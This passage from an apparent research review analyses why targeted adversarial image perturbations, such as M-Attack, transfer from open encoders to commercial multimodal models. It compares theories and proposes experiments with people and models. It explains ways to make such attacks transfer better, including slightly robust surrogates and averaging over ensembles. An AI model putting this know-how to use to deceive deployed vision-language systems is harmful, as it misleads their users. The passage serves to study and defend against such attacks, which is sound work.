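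If the perturbation also suppresses the source's features, it reduces $e_s$ for the model. The model could then compare the evidence for the owl and the harbour much as a person would, but with most of the evidence for the harbour missing.

### How far the human results support each reading

The best support for the planted-content reading comes from the experiments in which both answers were wrong. People's choices still shifted towards the class that the researchers had selected, which could not have happened if the pattern meant nothing to them. Even perturbations that look like noise must therefore contain something that people can use. M-Attack's perturbations may contain more of it, since they often show recognisable parts of the target when amplified. On this view, people and commercial models detect the same planted content, and people sensibly give it little weight.

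At a budget of 2, the perturbation moved people's choices 2 points from chance and the network's choices 35 points. Defenders of the shared-sensitivity reading can cite the size of this effect, which has two possible explanations. People may give a low weight to the whole pattern, or they may give an ordinary weight to a small part of it while the network responds mainly to the rest. Existing experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. The second is compatible with transfer through features that mean nothing to people. The images on which networks agreed with one another but not with people make it more plausible.

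### Testing people and models on the same images

The missing test would have people and commercial models judge the same M-Attack-V2 perturbations at several strengths. For each source image, researchers would compute one perturbation towards an owl and another towards a cat, which also has round eyes and a soft outline. They would scale both so that the largest change to any pixel value was 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Running a new search at each strength could produce a different pattern, whereas scaling would preserve the pattern except where pixel values reached the limits of their range.

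People and models would do the same two tasks. They would describe single altered images, to show how much weight they give the perturbation, and choose which of two versions of the same source image looks more like an owl or more like a cat. Controls would include mirrored perturbations and AttackVLM perturbations scaled to the same overall magnitude. The images would be large enough to show fine detail, and some people would see them briefly while others would have no time limit.

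The test would need many judgements at low strengths. If the judgements were independent, about 5,600 would be needed for a 2-point bias to reach three times its standard error, and about 625 for a 6-point bias. Agreement between people would be the upper limit for agreement between people and models, as in Reznik and colleagues' experiment.

If people needed four times the perturbation strength that a model needed, but the same images worked best on both and mirroring weakened the effect equally, that would be good evidence that people and models respond to the same pattern but weight it differently. If people stayed at chance until the owl was plainly visible, while models reported it at a budget of 4, that would support the shared-sensitivity reading.

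## Theories of transfer and what they predict about structure

Most explanations of why a commercial model and an open encoder would respond to the same faint pattern come from research on image classifiers. These explanations differ on what a perturbation contains, and therefore on whether people should be able to recognise anything in it.

### Predictive patterns that people miss

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations work because they contain real information about the target class. A classifier learns whatever patterns help it predict the label, and ordinary training gives it no reason to prefer patterns that people can see. In their formal version, a feature is a function $u$ that assigns a number to each image. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if

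$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,u(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

for some positive $\rho$, and robust if it stays useful under the worst perturbation that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,u(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma$$

for some positive $\gamma$. A non-robust feature meets only the first condition. Networks trained on similar data tend to find the same useful features, including the non-robust ones, so a perturbation that manipulates those features in one network should also work on another.

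To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For each picture in CIFAR-10, they picked a new class at random, added a small perturbation that made a standard classifier report that class, and gave the picture the new label. A photograph of a horse might therefore be labelled "ship". The perturbations had a root mean square of at most about 2.3 on the scale of 0 to 255. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95 per cent for normal training. On a nine-class selection from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy with the same method was 88 per cent.

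The network must therefore have learned something true about ships from the perturbations, but this could include a trace of a visible ship. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that faint robust cues in the perturbations could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 per cent accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues addressed this objection with a stricter version of the experiment, in which they relabelled every class by a fixed rule. All horses, for example, might become "ship". A network that learned from the visible animals would then call ordinary horses ships and score badly. Their network still classified 44 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

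Ilyas and colleagues also connected these features to transfer. They trained five kinds of network on the relabelled pictures, whose perturbations had been computed on a ResNet-50. The better a kind of network learned from those pictures, the more often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled ordinary networks of that kind.

This theory is the main scientific basis for the shared-sensitivity reading. Its advocates describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people and expect perturbations to look meaningless. But the theory's definitions don't require either, so a visible owl in a perturbation doesn't contradict the theory, though it would surprise the advocates.

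### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some perturbations contain no useful information at all. To find them, he changed the search. With $L$ for the classification loss, $f$ for the network under attack, $t$ now for the target class, and $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ for ten other networks trained on the same task, the search minimises

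$$L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y).$$

The first term pushes the attacked network towards the target, while the second keeps the other ten predicting the correct label. At a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, the resulting perturbations fooled the attacked network on 98.6 per cent of images but transferred to a newly trained network on 0.8 per cent. Perturbations from an ordinary search transferred on 52.1 per cent of images.

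Nakkiran then repeated the strict relabelling experiment. A network trained on images with ordinary perturbations classified 24 per cent of clean images correctly. One trained on images with the non-transferring perturbations classified 2.5 per cent correctly, well below chance, because it had learned the misleading visible content instead. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and pointed out that it strengthens their case, because the perturbations that failed to transfer also taught a new network almost nothing.

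Nakkiran's search removes whatever other networks respond to, while M-Attack's ensemble favours it. Flaws peculiar to one network are therefore a poor explanation for M-Attack's success.

The same search could help test whether visible structure matters for transfer. An attacker could raise the image's similarity to the owl on one CLIP encoder while keeping its embeddings on several others close to the harbour's. If the amplified perturbation still showed a clear owl but did not transfer, a recognisable owl would not be enough for transfer. If the owl disappeared, the other encoders probably respond to it, because the search would have had to remove it to keep their embeddings close to the harbour's.

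### Features that only one training method can use

Ilyas and colleagues used networks trained on labeled images in their experiments. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a feature can help a network predict labels without capturing anything real about the object. For example, a meaningless mark stamped on every picture of a ship would help a classifier identify ships. The paper therefore counts a feature as truly useful only if networks can learn from it under several training methods.

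One study used features extracted from classifiers to build two sets of images, one containing only robust features and the other only non-robust ones. It then trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by matching different views of a picture, by filling in hidden parts, and by removing noise. To score each network, it trained a simple classifier on the network's outputs and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy reached with a network trained the same way on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.65 when the network learned from labels but only 0.14 when it learned by removing noise.

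Perturbations transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

Perturbations transfer between CLIP and DINOv2 in both directions, and those computed on DINOv2 alone work about as well on GPT-4o as those from comparable CLIP encoders. Only CLIP learned from captions, so perturbations should transfer poorly between the two if the ones that fool commercial models relied on such shortcuts. By the standard of Li, Wang and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 therefore seems to exploit at least some real features.

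That inference goes well beyond their results. Their networks were small and trained on small images, and one of their transfer tests used a budget of only 4. CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on very large web datasets with methods that teach an encoder to tell pictures apart, so the two may share shortcuts that a network trained to remove noise would lack. A stronger test would compute targeted perturbations on an encoder trained only to fill in hidden parts of images and try them on commercial models.

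The paper also shows that a network can learn from recognisable content and still be easy to fool. Networks trained on images with only robust features classified clean pictures almost as well as ordinary networks did, but had almost no resistance to strong attacks at a budget of 4.

### Small parts of recognisable things

Robust and non-robust features may be less separate than these experiments suggest. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger patterns that people recognise. For example, a small perturbation can add or remove the barring on one feather, which also predicts "owl", much more easily than it can erase the outline of the whole bird. People might not recognise the barring on its own, even though it is part of an owl. Springer and colleagues describe such features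 as entangled with robust ones and distinguish them from artefacts, which happen to predict a label in one dataset but have nothing to do with how the object looks.

To look for entanglement, they trained a classifier on perturbed, relabelled images, so that it could learn only from non-robust features. They then tested it on images in which only robust features were informative. They made each test image by adjusting a random picture until an adversarially trained network represented it like a chosen photograph. If non-robust features were all artefacts, the classifier should have done no better than chance.

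The model got 21 to 23 per cent of these CIFAR-10 images right, against 10 per cent by chance. It scored 11 to 14 per cent when the labels were changed by a fixed rule, which guards against Goh's objection. On nine ImageNet classes, where chance is 11 per cent, it scored 24 to 31 per cent in the first version and 22 to 24 per cent with the fixed rule. Even the scores just above chance are informative, because a classifier that had learned from the misleading visible content should fall below chance. But an ordinary classifier scored 56 to 80 per cent on the same CIFAR-10 images, so entangled features are a limited part of the explanation there.

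On this account, a perturbation should contain fragments of the target, such as a patch of feather texture or the edge of an eye. These fragments could look like noise in one perturbation and form a picture when a search combines enough of them. This fits the recognisable averages that Menn and colleagues obtained from hundreds of classifiers. It would also explain how M-Attack's perturbations could show parts of an owl without showing a whole owl.

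### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer and colleagues predicted that if networks share robust features more widely than non-robust ones, a surrogate that relies more on robust features should produce perturbations that transfer better. They supported the premise by rebuilding test images from the features of different networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 58 per cent of images rebuilt from another ordinary network's features, and 80 per cent of those rebuilt from a slightly robust network's.

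Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, then tested transfer on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target class, at a budget of 16. Every surrogate was a ResNet-50, adversarially trained to varying strengths. The table gives targeted success rates, in per cent, on three other networks. The robustness setting is the size of the perturbations used in training, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

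| Robustness setting | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 79 | 33 | 11 |
| 1 | 62 | 36 | 27 |

The robustness involved is very small. For a 224-by-224 image, a setting of 1 corresponds to a root mean square change of about two thirds of one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

The search already shifted and resized the image at random, smoothed the gradient and used momentum, all of which help M-Attack and its successors. With an ordinary surrogate, it still almost never made CLIP classify the image as the target. Favouring smooth, shift-tolerant patterns is therefore not enough for transfer, and the surrogate must also have suitable features. M-Attack may work with ordinary encoders because its CLIP surrogates are more similar to commercial models than a ResNet-50 is to CLIP.

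Springer and colleagues ran another attack, much closer to M-Attack, in which the altered photograph had to match a target photograph's internal representation instead of a class label. On the vision transformer, the average similarity to the target rose from 0.07 with an ordinary surrogate to 0.21 at settings of 0.25 and 0.5, then fell to 0.09 at a setting of 5. On CLIP, it rose from 0.53 to 0.61, then fell to 0.57. CLIP's figures probably start higher because of its high baseline similarity.

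The simplest planted-content reading does not easily explain why transfer falls at high robustness. Other research has found that the features of robust networks are easier for people to interpret, so perturbations made with more robust surrogates should show the target more clearly. If only clarity mattered, transfer should keep improving. Springer and colleagues suggest that very robust networks do not use many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use, so their perturbations leave those features unchanged.

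A simpler possible explanation is that a very robust surrogate's output is hard to change within a perturbation budget of 16, so the search may produce only a weak version of the target. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could compute perturbations on surrogates of different robustness and scale them to have equal effects on those surrogates. They would also need to ask people which perturbations they recognise, since the transfer experiments did not measure visibility.

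### Three features in two dimensions

The theories so far concern patterns in images, but another attributes vulnerability to perturbations to how a network stores what it has learned. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature gets a direction, but there are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly changes the reading of others. A network can tolerate this overlap when most features are absent from most inputs, because the features then rarely interfere with one another.

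A small example shows how an attacker can use the overlap. Suppose a network stores "owl", "boat" and "brick" in two dimensions:

$$v_{\text{owl}} = (1, 0), \qquad v_{\text{boat}} = (0, 1), \qquad v_{\text{brick}} = (0.6, -0.8).$$

It reads each feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the current representation, and reports the highest reading. The harbour photograph contains one unit of "boat", so its representation is (0, 1). The readings are 1 for boat, 0 for owl and −0.8 for brick.

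Now the attacker adds 0.75 units of "brick" and no owl. The representation becomes (0.45, 0.4). The readings are 0.45 for owl, 0.40 for boat and −0.05 for brick, so the network outputs "owl". A person inspecting the perturbation would see only a faint brick texture.

The most efficient attack uses all three features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, prove for a simple linear network that the best change to each feature $i$ is proportional to

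$$v_i \cdot (v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{source}}).$$

In the example, this gives 1 for owl, −1 for boat and 1.4 for brick. About half of the perturbation's squared size goes into brick, a quarter into adding owl and a quarter into removing boat. The attack needs a total change of about 0.50, compared with 0.71 if the network had a third dimension to keep the features separate.

With many features, the overlaps can dominate. Suppose the owl and boat directions are at right angles, and each of $N$ other features has a dot product with the owl direction that differs by $d$ from its dot product with the boat direction. The owl's share of the squared size of the best perturbation is then

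$$\frac{1}{2 + N d^2}.$$

With 1,000 other features and $d = 0.1$, the share is one twelfth, but the owl component is a hundred times larger in squared size than any of the other 1,000. A perturbation of this kind could consist mostly of unrelated features and still contain a recognisable owl. The calculation assumes that an attacker can adjust each feature separately, which is rarely possible with real images.

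### Two versions of the superposition theory

Elhage and colleagues found that the vulnerability of their small networks more than tripled as superposition formed, but they were reluctant to say how much this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples. In networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition generally brought more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust versions more accurately, which is indirect evidence that those versions have less superposition. Nobody can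 yet directly set the amount of superposition in such a network, so they could not test whether it causes ResNet-18's vulnerability.

They say a theory should explain, among other things, why perturbations look like noise. Their explanation is that an attack activates many features that are unrelated to the target except that their directions overlap with it. This doesn't explain why M-Attack's perturbations have visible structure, so that exception needs its own explanation.

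Averaging perturbations over several surrogate encoders could improve transfer and make the target concept clearer, in both cases by removing what is peculiar to each encoder. Suppose four encoders all have an owl feature, but each has its own accidental overlaps. Averaging their perturbations preserves the owl and partly cancels the rest. In the example with 1,000 other features, the squared size of the unrelated part falls by a factor of four, and the owl's share rises from 8 to 22 per cent.

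Stevinson and colleagues conclude instead that an attack exploiting overlaps between features transfers when both networks have similar overlaps. They trained small networks on artificial data and varied which features tended to occur together. When features were independent, networks with different random starting points arranged them differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. Strong correlations across all the features made the networks arrange them in nearly the same way, and 98 per cent transferred. Averaging over surrogates would not remove these shared overlaps.

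In vision transformers trained on ordinary image sets, the arrangement also varied little between training runs, and similar classes, such as cats and dogs, ended up close together. An attack's effects on other classes followed the overlaps. For example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The correlation between these effects and the overlaps was 0.89 when the researchers squeezed ten classes into two dimensions. It fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions, and the attacks then acted mostly on the source and target classes.

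This version is more compatible with visible structure. If the shared overlaps link owls with hawks and cats, a perturbation that exploits them might contain feathers, ears and round eyes, and could well look owl-like to people. But shared overlaps can also come from coincidences in the training data. If the web contains many pictures of owls on brick walls, several encoders might link owls with brick, and a perturbation that exploits this link could transfer without looking like an owl.

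Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Their image experiments also focus on the final layer of classifiers with at most 200 classes, while a commercial encoder may represent far more concepts across many layers.

Researchers could use sparse autoencoders to apply the theory to M-Attack. Gorton and Lewis found that a strong attack raised the number of active features in ResNet-18's last stage from 126 to 351. The same count could be run on an open CLIP encoder for the harbour, the owl photograph and the altered harbour. If the altered image activated mainly the owl photograph's features, that would support the planted-content reading. If it activated hundreds of features that neither photograph activates, much of the perturbation's effect would come from overlap, even if the perturbation clearly looked like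 an owl.

### Changing the picture or changing the representation

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change the input, which every model receives in the same form, from attacks that change one model's internal representations, which another model may arrange quite differently. M-Attack measures success on embeddings, which differ from one encoder to another, but it changes the input, which may help explain why its perturbations transfer.

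The proof uses two networks that compute the same function. The first turns an image into a representation $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, so its outputs are identical. If the image changes by $\delta$, both networks output $w \cdot \phi(x+\delta)$, so the change transfers perfectly. Adding $r$ to the representation instead adds $w \cdot r$ to the first network's output but $w \cdot Qr$ to the second's.

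If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best change for the first network typically has an effect on the second that is $1/\sqrt{H}$ the size of its effect on the first, or about 4 per cent for 512 dimensions. This effect is equally likely to push the output in the right or wrong direction, so it averages to zero.

Experiments with ten CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same design supported the distinction between changes to the input and changes to internal representations. Input changes transferred well, while internal changes mostly did not, apart from occasional successes at the first layer. Internal changes did transfer between fine-tuned versions of one language model, whose representations were almost identical.

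M-Attack is an input attack by this definition. It uses the surrogates' embeddings to decide how to change the pixels, but the closed model receives only the picture and computes its own embedding. The surrogate and the closed model don't need to use the same coordinates. If the closed model's embeddings were a rotated copy of the surrogate's, all cosine similarities would be the same, and an image that matched the owl in one would match it in the other. An attack on representations would instead add the difference between the owl's and the harbour's CLIP embeddings to the closed model's internal activations, which an outsider cannot do.

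Many open multimodal models use an adapter, a small network that converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can process. Gupta and colleagues found that different models' adapters produced dissimilar representations of the same images, and they argue that images act like changes to internal representations in such models. Images meant to change a model's behavior have transferred less readily than images that change how the model describes them.

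M-Attack can succeed despite these differences because it targets the embedding of a real photograph. Any competent model's adapter has learned to handle photographs of owls, so if the encoder's output resembles its output for such a photograph, the model should describe an owl, however the adapter transforms that output.

The theory does not predict whether perturbations that transfer will have visible structure. Its proof assumes two networks that give the same output for every possible input, so either a faint owl or a meaningless texture could transfer. Real networks agree on most ordinary photographs, and the dispute is about which perturbed images they also agree on.

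### Which theories the structured perturbations favour

The entanglement account fits the structured perturbations best. If it is right, perturbations that transfer should contain recognisable fragments. It also correctly predicted that slightly robust surrogates would improve targeted transfer. Evidence that DINOv2 and CLIP share some of the features behind these attacks favours it over explanations based on shortcuts specific to one training method. However, the direct evidence for it is limited, because entangled features raised accuracy only modestly in the experiments designed to find them.

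The theory of Ilyas and colleagues is compatible with a visible owl if non-robust features can be visible. Their relabelling experiment still shows that perturbations can carry a lot of information that people don't notice, so the closed model may not be using the owl. Superposition is also compatible with a visible owl, and it is the only one of these theories that explains in detail how a perturbation could contain a clear owl and still get most of its effect from unrelated features.

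The structured perturbations are evidence mainly against two stronger claims, that successful perturbations always look like noise to people and that they exploit only one network's flaws. Nakkiran never made the second claim, and his experiments make it implausible for any perturbation that transfers.
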